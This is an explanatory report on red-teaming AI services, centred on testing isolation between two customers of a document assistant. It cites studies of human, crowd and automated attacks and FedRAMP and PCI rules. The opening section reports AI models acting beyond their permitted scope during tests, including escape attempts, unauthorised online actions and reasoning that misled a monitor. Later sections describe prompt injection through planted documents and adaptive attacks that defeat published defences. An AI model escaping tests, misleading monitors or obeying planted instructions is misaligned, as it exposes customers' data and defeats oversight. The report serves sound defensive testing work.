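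- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, so that the testers can find its weak points.
- The testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target may look for another.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It also phrases limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.
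- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

A penetration tester would recognize most of this. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope, which is the first thing FedRAMP would expect in the rules of engagement. The live monitor is the more important addition, because an AI agent can work for many hours without a person watching. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

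Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But one of its monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, so cutting it off isn't always an option. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

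The same danger applies to the document assistant if its provider uses an AI agent as the attacker. FedRAMP requires tests between tenants to run on the production system, because development copies rarely match it. Real customers' files would then be on the same servers as the two test accounts, and an agent that found a way out of one test account might reach those files as well as the other account.

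### Legal protection for outside testers

Independent testers have no signed agreement with the provider. To check whether a service leaks data, a researcher has to do some of what an attacker would do, and the provider may close her account or sue her for it. A "safe harbor" is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Supporters argue that without one, careful researchers will stay away or keep quiet about what they find, while criminals will keep attacking. That would leave testing to the provider's own team, which tests what the provider tells it to.

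Developers still have reasons to restrict access. Ahmad and colleagues point out that if a tester discovers a new way around a model's safeguards and the method becomes known, others may use it to misuse the model. Outside testers may also gain an unfair advantage in their research or business by seeing a model early. Developers may prefer internal teams where outside testing would raise legal problems or expose intellectual property.

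These concerns are strongest for unreleased models and models without safeguards, and much weaker for released products, which anyone with an account can already use. A reasonable compromise would be to broadly protect good-faith testing of released products and reserve deeper access for testers under contract.

Published terms have moved some way towards this. Microsoft warns that breaking its rules may lead to suspension or legal action, but it offers a "Bounty Legal Safe Harbor" for individuals who test security in good faith. It also encourages attempts to get around the restrictions on its AI systems. AWS had adopted standard terms for researchers by April 2024, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting*. The terms came from Disclose.io, a project that publishes legal wording for this purpose.

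Both companies present these terms as part of their security programmes, so a researcher studying discriminatory or dangerously wrong answers might not have the same protection. Microsoft also reserves the right to act against anything that appears malicious, "regardless of intent", which leaves testers with some risk.

A provider's promise also cannot authorize a researcher to read another customer's files. Being allowed to open a second account is therefore very important for isolation testing, because researchers can use one of their own accounts to attack the other without needing anyone else's consent.

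Deeper access still depends on individual contracts. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

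## Who should be on the team, and does it change what is found?

The provider has to choose its testers as carefully as it chooses their access, because access is of little use to testers who don't know what to do with it. A chemist with two test accounts and two weeks could learn a good deal about what the document assistant will reveal on explosives, but never think to alter the tenant label on a request. The evidence suggests that the choice of testers changes what a team finds, although little of it comes from experiments in which different teams attacked the same system under the same conditions.

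### Four kinds of team

An organiser can pick experts, pay crowdworkers, use a language model as the attacker, or combine these. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual teams can differ.

| Team | Cost | Independence | Knowledge of the system | Typical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | High per person | Good if they come from outside, though they may have business or research interests | Deep in their subject, often slight on the product | Anything outside their subject |
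| Crowd | Low per attack, but high in total once staff time is included | Few ties to the provider, but it sets their pay and instructions | Usually limited to what a chat window shows | Harms that take time or special knowledge to produce |
| Language models | Low per attempt after set-up; hard targets can need a lot of computing | Depends entirely on who sets their goals | Whatever access and documents the operator supplies | Goals nobody specified; failures a program can't score |
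| Mixture | High at first, then cheaper to repeat | Depends on who leads it | Potentially the best of the four, if members share what they learn | Gaps that the people pass on to the program |

Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI has used manual, automated and mixed testing. They warn that smaller organisations may not be able to afford outside testing like OpenAI's at scale. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also lists the need for skilled staff, planning and time as burdens of manual testing, and cites research supporting a combination of people and automation.

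OpenAI's testing of DALL-E 3 was such a mixture. Testers with open-ended instructions found gaps in the defences against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to write many more prompts modelled on theirs, and to check whether the product refused or safely reworded each one. The company could easily repeat this test on later versions. But because the generated prompts are based on what the testers found, they are unlikely to involve a second customer if no tester has thought of one.

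### How OpenAI chose its experts

For GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, OpenAI gave priority to expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it put more weight on experience with misleading images and with bias in how pictures represent people. The difference makes sense because GPT-4 could explain a laboratory procedure, while DALL-E 3 could produce a convincing picture of something that never happened.

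OpenAI's staff usually draw up the first list of subjects to test, because they have seen the early results and know how the model was developed. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' education, gender, age, location and languages. They argue from examples and do not report a trial in which two differently chosen groups tested the same model. In one example, scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, which a generalist could hardly have graded.

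Ahmad and colleagues say each subject should ideally come with questions like those in a threat model, including who might suffer, a question Microsoft's scheme leaves out. OpenAI's sample questions on cybersecurity ask whether the model could help someone find software flaws or write deceptive emails. A security expert recruited on that basis would study what the model can do for a hacker, but the provider of the document assistant needs her to hack the assistant itself.

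### What 324 crowdworkers found

Crowdsourcing provides many testers, rather than testers chosen for their expertise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. The work ran from November 2021 to June 2022, so the models are long out of date, but the paper discloses an unusual amount about the testers.

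Each worker talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. After every turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The crowd produced 38,961 attacks. Workers did not know which of several models they were talking to. On an automatic measure of harm, their attacks showed that models Anthropic had trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while plain language models did not.

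Ganguli and colleagues collected nearly 39,000 attacks, but about 50 workers produced about 80% of them, and some workers were much better at it than others. They found that this had not distorted their comparison of models. The concentration is more of a problem for discovering new kinds of failure, because the attacks mostly reflect what about 50 people thought of.

People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among their ratings and the original attackers' was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers left out the attackers' ratings and reduced the scale to yes or no. A cross-tenant test, an attack from one test customer's account on another's, should cause less of this disagreement.

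The crowd missed some kinds of attack. None of its attacks involved writing computer code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that one model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the crowd's data contains no attacks of this kind. When workers raised technical subjects such as weapons or drugs, Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether the workers knew enough to judge the answers.

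Another 916 attacks were attempts to get personal information, and the model made up some of the addresses it gave. The document assistant could easily do the same. A tester logged in as the contractor might get a plausible strategy memo that the model had made up, and she would need to know the law firm's test files to tell it from a leak.

The crowd's pay came to at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

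### Why crowds return to easy harms

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, regardless of what they found. They could finish at least two sets an hour, spending six minutes or less on each attack. Some workers reasonably responded to these terms by writing a template that asked for an insult and changing the target's name each time, which let them produce many attacks with little thought.

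Pay is only part of the explanation. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue in *STAR* that people with open-ended instructions tend to drift towards weaknesses they already know or can exploit easily. Rewarding easily identified harms strengthens this tendency, and a time limit would too. A tester with an hour can provoke a rude answer within minutes and then has good reason to try a variation. Attacking the document assistant through a planted letter takes much longer, because the tester has to write the letter, wait for the service to file it, and then log in as a lawyer to see whether the attack worked.

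Adding people to a red team is expensive, and Weidinger and colleagues point out that new members may attack the same weakness as existing ones. They tried changing the instructions given to the team instead.

### What structured instructions changed

STAR, a method developed at Google DeepMind, replaces the open invitation with a specific assignment assembled by a program. In January 2024, 225 testers used it to hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model. Each assignment named a rule for the model to break, a level of aggression and a type of use, such as searching for information. Assignments on hate speech and stereotypes also named a demographic group. The tester chose a topic before starting. The organisers paid testers for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

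To see what difference this made, Weidinger and colleagues took samples from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 crowd and the DEF CON event and sorted them into 20 clusters by subject. STAR's largest clusters were gender bias and racism, as its instructions were meant to produce. Anthropic's crowd concentrated on requests for help with malicious acts, and many of the DEF CON conversations concerned passwords and personal data. Weidinger and colleagues think neither of these subjects was a main aim of the organisers. That is doubtful for DEF CON, which included a credit card challenge.

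Structured instructions seem to let an organiser direct a crowd's effort without narrowing the range of attacks. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the three groups attacked different models under different rules.

A fourth sample contained conversations that users of a real system had flagged because the model behaved badly. Its largest cluster, ordinary advice and recommendations, contained 954 of the 3,165 conversations. The same cluster contained 52 of STAR's 3,976 conversations, 20 of Anthropic's 3,767 and 16 of DEF CON's 3,883. Differences in writing style may explain part of the gap, but all three groups seem to have largely overlooked the subject that produced the most complaints in real use.

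STAR also changed who judged the results. Members of a demographic group assessed attacks aimed at that group, while medical professionals and fact-checkers assessed attacks in their own fields. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and gave their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both sets of reasons and added a rating.

The organisers also had people outside the targeted group rate some of the same material. Group members thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper gives the combined rate for outsiders as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Neither fits well with two separate rates of 41%, so the separate results are safer to use.

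Matching the attackers to the targeted group did not significantly change how often they succeeded. So, at least for hate speech, the choice of judges had a clearer effect than the choice of attackers.

The document assistant's provider could adopt structured assignments. It might ask one tester to act as the contractor and use an uploaded file to try to change the answers the law firm gets. It might ask another to act as the contractor and use an uploaded file to try to obtain a file the contractor should not see. Without such assignments, most of the team would probably spend its time trying to get the memo through the chat window. Weidinger and colleagues concede that specialists may find rigid instructions a hindrance, and suggest using them as starting points in that case.

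### People against programs

A program can send the five-hundredth variation of an attack as easily as the first, so automation should help with attacks that reward persistence. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The attempts were made on Crucible, a free platform for practising attacks on language models, which is run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode.

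Mulla and colleagues treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used any automation and 47.6% of those in which they worked only by hand. They used automation in only 347 of roughly 6,600 cases.

The gap probably overstates what automation adds. Users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program may already be better attackers. The researchers also had to infer who used automation from patterns in the data, and they labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so a very persistent person working by hand could be misclassified.

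The two methods had different strengths. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes for automated ones, partly because people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in a minute or two. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts and automated sessions 472.5. In one session, a program attacking a chatbot connected to a database failed 613 times before it obtained a protected entry. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up after a few dozen failures. This case is the most like the document assistant, which is connected to a store of files.

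On a few challenges, one method succeeded and the other failed completely. Automated attacks solved 56% of cases on a challenge called deeptweak, and manual attacks solved none. On another, squeeze3, all seven solutions came from people working by hand, but only about two users had tried automation, so this is weak evidence that manual attacks work better there.

Mulla and colleagues recommend having people find a promising approach and programs explore variations on it. Their data don't establish that this mix works better, since purely automated work succeeded in 76.9% of cases and mixed work in 63.1%. The mixed rate may be lower because users turned to automation after failing by hand, which would mean the mixed group faced harder problems.

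Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, make a stronger case for using people. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

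Two of the defences are meant to keep a model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after any untrusted material. A fixed set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search, in which a language model kept suggesting changes to the attack, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a contest, over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. They succeeded in every scenario of the contest, though the fixed attacks failed in all of them.

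The contest figures are counts and the search figures are rates, so they are not a sound basis for ranking people against programs. The search also had a generous computing budget. Nasr and colleagues still regard people as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence. They also want good automated attacks, because large human contests are expensive and people differ in skill.

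The results suggest that adapting each attack to the result of the previous one matters more than whether a person or a program carries it out. A provider that runs a fixed list of prompts every night misses most of the benefit of automated testing.

Both studies are also somewhat dated, and the 2026 incidents at Anthropic suggest that the balance has since moved towards automation. Neither study was designed to measure attacks from one customer's account on another's, so applying their success rates to that problem would be risky.

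### Own staff or outsiders

An employee can look up how the document assistant attaches a tenant label to each request, while an outsider might spend days working it out. Ahmad and colleagues find internal teams useful at the start for suggesting where outside testers should look. Outsiders bring knowledge that the company lacks, and their independence reduces real or apparent conflicts of interest.

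Knowing the system well also has a drawback. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company testers, contractors, engineers and university researchers. One said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Another recalled a manager telling the team not to use any attack already documented online because the engineers would have fixed it, an assumption a red team could have tested.

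Testing came late in most of these organisations. Eleven participants said it started after the software was finished, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a delay. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. When another team found a way into the internal systems of a weather forecasting product, its leaders angrily ordered it to stop.

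Both accounts came from contractors, so hiring an outside company evidently does not guarantee independence if the people who commission the test also want the product released on time. The document assistant's provider could reduce the pressure by testing earlier and having the team report to someone not responsible for the release date. Ren and colleagues similarly recommend red teaming throughout development.

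Organisations can also narrow the work until it finds very little. One outside expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A tester at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would look at another company first. A highly skilled team there could still have no influence over what the company fixes.

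The participants' attitude to automation contrasts with the Crucible results. Eleven of the 15 testers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, complaining that they were inaccurate or poorly suited to their work. One tester, however, used ChatGPT to rewrite scarce examples of misinformation into many versions, and his team then adopted the method.

Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal contacts, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The interviews show how a company can pay for a red team and still learn little from it, but they cannot show how common these problems are, in China or elsewhere.

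### The strain on testers

Some testers spend their days reading or viewing material that most people would avoid. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this work, and the need to think like an attacker, can harm testers psychologically, especially those from marginalised groups. Participants in the Chinese study described labelling graphic images and video as particularly hard, and most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support.

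The work often fell to people with little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. This imbalance could affect the results of a test as well as the people doing it, because an intern is in a weak position to insist that a senior engineer fix something. One participant, a woman, said that her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after male colleagues complained of its effects. Only two of the 17 participants were women, so her account is thin evidence for a general pattern.

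Anthropic tried to limit the strain in its 2022 study. Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals who protect people from harmful content online, and then took several precautions:

- The instructions warned workers what they might see.
- Attackers could choose topics within their own tolerance.
- Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it.
- Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, with no quota to meet.
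- A shared chat channel gave reviewers daily contact with each other and with the researchers.

Anthropic also surveyed the reviewers and received 49 responses from 15 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated feeling upset at 0.31 on average and feeling attentive at 1.73. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the survey was optional, Anthropic both paid the reviewers and ran the survey, and no comparison group worked without the precautions. The reviewers worked with text, so the results may not apply to people who review images.

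Automation can reduce how much disturbing material people have to see, but one of the Chinese participants pointed out that somebody first has to label such material to train the tools. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push to automate red teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation, and argues that tools should support human judgement and protect testers' expertise and well-being.

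A cross-tenant test on the document assistant is easier in this respect. Its test files are invented contracts and memos, so most of the team should see nothing disturbing.

### Staffing the document assistant

The provider may already have a content-safety team that is good at getting a model to produce prohibited content, but such a team usually lacks three kinds of specialist that a cross-tenant test needs. Identity and access specialists understand how a service verifies users' identities and controls what they can see. Cloud infrastructure specialists know how rented storage and networks keep customers separate. Model serving specialists understand the software that runs the language model for many customers at once.

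The table follows from how the assistant works, and not from any trial of different teams.

| Skill | What this person would test | Does a content-safety team usually have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Whether the contractor can obtain the law firm's files by altering a request; whether an old login still works after someone leaves | Rarely |
| Cloud infrastructure | Whether storage, backups and activity logs keep the two companies' data apart | Rarely |
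| Model serving | Whether servers ever send an answer to the wrong company, reuse one company's stored work for the other, or let one slow the other down | Rarely |
| Retrieval | Whether the search filter works for every type of file and question | Sometimes |
| Prompt injection | Whether the contractor's letter can make the law firm's assistant send out the memo | Usually |
| Legal knowledge | Whether an answer gives away the law firm's strategy without quoting the memo | Only if the team already tests legal advice |
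| Test leadership | Whether the team has tried every route in the scope, stayed within the rules and recorded who owns each leaked item | Usually, except for recording ownership |

One person can cover several rows, so a small provider might manage with three or four testers. It would make sense to bring in outsiders for the first three rows and have one of the provider's engineers explain the system to them. The engineer should probably not choose the attacks, since she may avoid the parts she built and trusts. Once the team has found a promising attack, a program can try hundreds of variations overnight, but it should be able to reach only the two test accounts.

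## How is isolation between customers tested?

In a cross-tenant test, the testers control two customer accounts. They put recognisable data in both, attack each account from the other, and look for data that has crossed over. The rules that require such tests for cloud and payment services specify little of the method, so testers have to base the procedure for the document assistant on how the product works.

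### Setting up the two customers

The provider creates one tenant for the invented law firm and one for the contractor. Each tenant needs users with several roles, such as an administrator, an ordinary employee, and a former employee whose account the administrator has closed. An administrator at the contractor can probably do things that a site manager can't, such as connecting an outside file store. Similarly, FedRAMP's 2022 guidance requires testers to use the highest permissions available to any customer when they attack a provider's own management systems.

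The two tenants also have to share as much infrastructure as real customers do. A large provider may divide its customers among several groups of servers. If the law firm and the contractor are in different groups, the test could find no leaks without exercising most of the software that separates customers within a group. An engineer should confirm that both are in the same group.

The two companies' files should cover the same subject, because retrieval usually passes on only the few passages that best match a question. If the law firm's files are all about a lawsuit and the contractor's are all about concrete deliveries, a question about concrete would bring up the contractor's own passages even with a broken search filter, and the testers would see nothing wrong. They are much more likely to notice a broken filter if both companies have files about the same building project.

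### Planting canaries

A canary is a unique marker that testers plant in one tenant's data. If it appears elsewhere, that proves a leak. It also helps testers tell a real leak from a memo the model made up. If the law firm's memo carries a reference code of eight random digits, an invented code has only a 1 in 100 million chance of matching it.

A model that summarises the memo may leave out the code, so each file should also contain an odd invented fact that a summary would probably keep. For example, the file could say that the firm will settle if the contractor rebuilds the north stairwell in oak. A program can search every answer for the codes, but a person has to read the answers to find the facts. A fact is also weaker proof, since a model might produce it by chance.

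The testers plant a different canary in every place where the service keeps the law firm's data:

- the text of a file, and separately its name
- a scanned document, which the service has to convert to text
- a saved conversation
- the firm's own settings, such as a standing instruction to answer formally
- the activity logs and backups, where an engineer can add a marker

Putting a different canary in each store helps the testers see where leaked data came from, but some stores copy from others. When a lawyer uploads the memo, the service also copies its text into the search index, so the same canary ends up in both the original and the index. An engineer can add a second marker to the copy in the index. Otherwise the testers will need logs to tell which copy leaked.

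Before attacking, a tester should log in as a lawyer and ask for each canary that a lawyer ought to be able to find. If the assistant can't find the memo for its owner, failing to find it for the contractor doesn't show that the two customers are isolated. Testers should also never type a law firm canary into the contractor's account, because the code would then be in the contractor's own history and seeing it there later would no longer prove a leak. They should keep the list of canaries outside the service for the same reason.

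### Listing what the customers share

The team then lists every component that handles both customers' data or requests. An engineer can help by tracing one question through the service, from login to answer, and then tracing an uploaded file. The upload is easy to forget, but it may pass through a queue, a text converter and a virus scanner that all customers use.

For each component, the testers ask how one customer could use it to read, change or disturb what belongs to the other. A small version of the resulting matrix might look like this:

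| Shared component | Read | Change | Disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and tenant label | The service accepts a contractor's request as the law firm's | The contractor alters a lawyer's permissions | Failed logins from the contractor lock the lawyers out |
| File storage and download page | The contractor downloads the memo | The contractor replaces or deletes the memo | The contractor's uploads use up space the lawyers need |
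| Search index | A contractor's question brings up a law firm passage | A contractor's file appears in the lawyers' search results | A flood of uploads keeps new law firm files out of the index |
| Saved conversations | The contractor opens a lawyer's conversation | The contractor adds a message to it | A huge export makes the lawyers' history unavailable |
| Model servers and prompt cache | An answer, or the time it takes, reveals part of a lawyer's prompt | Stored work from the contractor's prompt alters a lawyer's answer | Long requests from the contractor keep the lawyers waiting |

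The prompt cache in the last row stores intermediate results so that a server can skip work when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one. Testing whether response times reveal the cache's contents requires special methods.

The matrix has 15 cells, and testing in both directions makes 30. A team with two weeks can't give all of them equal attention. It might begin with the "read" column, since a leaked memo would do the most damage in a lawsuit. It should also record which cells it never tried, so that readers of the final report don't mistake an empty cell for a passed test.

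### Attacking in both directions

The testers attack through the ordinary interface, the API and the model. The site manager uses the interface to ask questions, upload files and open every page he can see. A tester sends API requests that name a file or conversation belonging to the law firm, to check whether the service still enforces its limits. She also tries to get the assistant to fetch or send something, either by asking for it or by planting an instruction in a document that the lawyers will search.

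The routes need separate tests because they may not use the same checks. The interface might hide the law firm's files while the API returns them to anyone who requests them by number. The assistant may have a third set of permissions. If it searches with the provider's access rights instead of the user's, the contractor could reach files through the assistant that he could not open directly.

The team then repeats the tests from the law firm's account against the contractor's. Isolation could hold in one direction and fail in the other, because the two customers use the same software but may have it set up differently. For example, the law firm might have paid for separate storage, or the contractor might still be on an older version of the search index.

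Testers should also repeat each probe. A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same question can produce a harmless answer nine times and part of the memo the tenth. Faults outside the model can also be intermittent. A service might attach the wrong tenant label only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, or only on one badly configured server. The testers should start a new conversation for every repeat, because earlier answers affect later ones, and spread the repeats over busy and quiet hours.

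### Calculating the leakage rate

The cross-tenant leakage rate is the share of probes from one tenant that return at least one item belonging to another:

leakage rate = probes that return another tenant's item ÷ all probes sent

Each repeat counts as a probe. Suppose the team sends 1,000 probes from the contractor's account, with these invented results:

| Route | Different requests | Repeats of each | Probes | Probes that returned a law firm item | Leakage rate |
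|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 40 | 20 | 800 | 12 | 1.5% |
| API | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Download page | 10 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All routes | 60 | | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |

The overall rate of 4.2% is correct but not very informative, because it depends on how the team divided its effort. If the testers had sent ten times as many chat probes with the same success rate, the overall rate would have fallen to about 1.8% (150 leaks in 8,200 probes) without any repair. The team should therefore report the rate for each route and each direction separately, along with the counts.

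On the download page, three of the ten requests leaked on every repeat, which suggests a missing check. In the chat window, the 12 leaks came from four questions, which leaked 5, 4, 2 and 1 times out of 20. If those frequencies are typical, a team that asked each question only once would have had a 51% chance of seeing no leak through the chat window (0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95). Even 20 repeats without a leak don't rule out one that occurs less often.

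The leakage rate has other limits. A probe that returns one file name counts the same as a probe that returns the whole memo, so the team also has to describe what leaked. An attack that changes or slows the answers the lawyers get may leak nothing, so for those attacks the team would report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal.

### Why a refusal is not proof of isolation

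Suppose the site manager asks about the law firm's settlement plans and the assistant replies that it can't discuss other companies' files. The tester can't tell from this reply whether the filter worked. The filter may have worked, leaving the model with nothing from the law firm to reveal. It may have failed and put the memo in the model's input, and the model then declined to repeat it. Or the assistant may have refused because of how the question was worded and never searched.

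The second case is an isolation failure because the law firm's memo has already entered the contractor's request. The only remaining barrier is the model's judgement, which varies between attempts, and an attacker can try to get around it by rephrasing. The assistant might also list the memo as a source below its refusal, or save the passage in a log that the contractor's administrator can read.

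To tell the cases apart, the testers need to see what the search returned to the model. In the invented test, the logs might show that law firm passages reached the model in 120 of the 800 chat probes. These probes came from six questions, and the filter failed on all 20 repeats of each. Only 12 of the 120 answers revealed anything from the passages. The leakage rate is therefore 1.5% when measured from the answers and 15% when measured from the search results. The second rate is a better guide to whether the filter works. An outside researcher without access to the logs can measure only the first, and should not report a refusal as evidence that the filter worked.

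### From a canary to a repair

When a canary turns up in the wrong account, the testers first rule out innocent explanations. A tester may have pasted the code into the wrong window, or the script that runs the probes may have mixed up the results. In a real dispute, the law firm might have sent the contractor the document.

They then follow the request through the logs. The point at which the law firm's data first appears usually narrows down the cause:

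- If the request carried the law firm's tenant label, the fault lies in the login or in the software that attaches labels.
- If the label was right but the search returned a law firm passage, the filter failed.
- If the model's input contained nothing from the law firm but the answer did, the data came by another route. The server may have delivered an answer meant for a lawyer, or reused stored work.

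Similarly, FedRAMP's 2022 guidance requires testers to describe the whole chain in the final report if several flaws could combine into a more serious attack. In the invented test, all six questions that got past the filter might concern scanned documents, because the service adds the tenant label to ordinary files but not to text extracted from scans.

The provider could instruct the model never to discuss other customers, which might eliminate the 12 leaks but leave the 120 failed searches unchanged. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the risk from a flaw, from remediation, which removes the flaw. The new instruction would be a mitigation, while correctly labelling the scanned text, including text already in the index, would be a remediation.

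The same rules recommend deadlines for at least reducing the risk from a flaw. For the most serious flaws, where attackers can reach the flaw from the internet and can probably exploit it, providers should do this within four days of evaluating it. The limit is 12 hours in the strictest class of certification.

After the repair, the testers rerun the original probes with new canaries, because the old ones are now in logs and test accounts. They also try other file types and other routes to the same data. Finally, a lawyer checks that she can still find the memo, since a filter that blocks everyone would also pass these tests. A program can then repeat the probes every night with little effort, as long as someone keeps adding new ones.

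### What FedRAMP required in 2022

FedRAMP's guidance of June 2022 lists six attack vectors, or routes of attack, that testers must try on every cloud service seeking US government approval. One is "tenant to tenant", in which testers use their access to one customer's space to try to compromise another's. The set-up must let them test every aspect of the service, including authentication, data access, user permissions and sessions. The guidance says testers "should" get two full production tenants, which is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement.

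A provider needs approval from the responsible government official to leave out a mandatory attack, and the testers may record the omission as a high risk. The first test must be no more than six months before the provider submits its assessment, and later tests must follow at least every 12 months unless an official approves a different schedule.

Services built on top of others get an exemption. If the document assistant runs on rented storage that already has FedRAMP authorisation, its testers don't have to repeat attacks that the storage company's own assessment covered. The assistant's provider must still justify each protection it claims to inherit. The exemption avoids a lot of duplicate work, and providers often couldn't test the lower layer anyway, since AWS doesn't let customers test its services.

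But the exemption could leave a gap in an AI product. Suppose the provider rents its language model from another authorised company. To that company, the provider is a single customer, and the law firm and the contractor are two sources of requests within one account. A tenant-to-tenant test of the model company's service would check whether the provider can reach another client, but probably not whether the contractor can reach the law firm. The provider's testers therefore have to test that separation themselves, even if the model company's service has passed its own test.

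### What changed in June 2026

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June 2026. They took effect on 4 July and become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). They cover two paths to certification. Rev5 is the older path, based on a NIST catalogue of security controls, and 20x is its replacement.

FedRAMP has changed CA-08, the control that requires penetration testing. The older version, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing (L)(M)(H)*, referred providers to the penetration test guidance, with its list of mandatory attacks. The new version, in FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, refers them to the vulnerability rules instead and lets them decide how often to test and which systems to include. This fits a wider reform in which FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set for such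 controls and expects providers to set their own, as its *What's Changing in 2026* explains.

The vulnerability rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. They require providers to look for flaws continuously, using suitable techniques such as penetration testing, scanning or bug bounties. Neither these rules nor the new text of CA-08 mentions an attack from one tenant on another.

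On the Rev5 path, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) still requires an independent assessment at least once a year, with minimum contents set by certification class. Class B assessments must include penetration testing. The stricter classes C and D require penetration testing by an independent team, plus red-team exercises. But these rules don't mention a second tenant either. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, although existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

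The two-tenant test therefore no longer seems to be an explicit requirement, though FedRAMP hasn't clearly withdrawn it. FedRAMP (2026) does not list the 2022 guidance among its retired documents. In *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, Elevate, a consultancy that advises providers on these tests, similarly interprets the new rules as replacing a fixed list of attacks with a scope that the provider defines. It warns that a test that leaves out the most likely targets "produces a clean report that means nothing".

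The new rules could still give a provider good reasons to test isolation. They require it to keep checking that its systems work as documented, which should include checking any documented claim that customers can't see each other's files. It must also give assessors evidence that its protections are effective, not only that they exist. For the document assistant, that evidence could come from a canary test, which would show whether the filter keeps the memo from the contractor. A screenshot of the filter's settings would show only that the filter exists.

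The new approach has an advantage for products that change every month, because providers should automatically check samples of new or significantly changed components. A new search index therefore shouldn't have to wait for the annual test. The disadvantage is that providers now have to remember to include a second customer without being told to, and published red-team designs often leave that customer out.

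### What the payment card rules require

Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, has required providers that host many customers to use penetration tests to confirm, at least every six months, that the controls separating those customers work. WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments* reproduces the relevant text from version 4.0.1. According to the standard, the tests are repeated because a change in the provider's technology could accidentally open a hole affecting all its customers.

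The standard suggests, as good practice, creating temporary environments that represent customers, then trying to get into one from another and from the internet. This resembles the two-tenant test but focuses on access, so a team could follow the suggestion without checking whether the contractor can slow down the law firm's service.

A second requirement, in WithPCI's *11.4.7 Additional requirement for multi-tenant service providers only*, is that the provider must either show customers evidence of suitable penetration tests or promptly give them access to run their own. The provider may redact parts of the results, but the rest must prove that the testing met the standard. The standard mentions that a provider may be concerned about one customer's testers affecting other customers, but it still doesn't allow the provider to forbid testing altogether.

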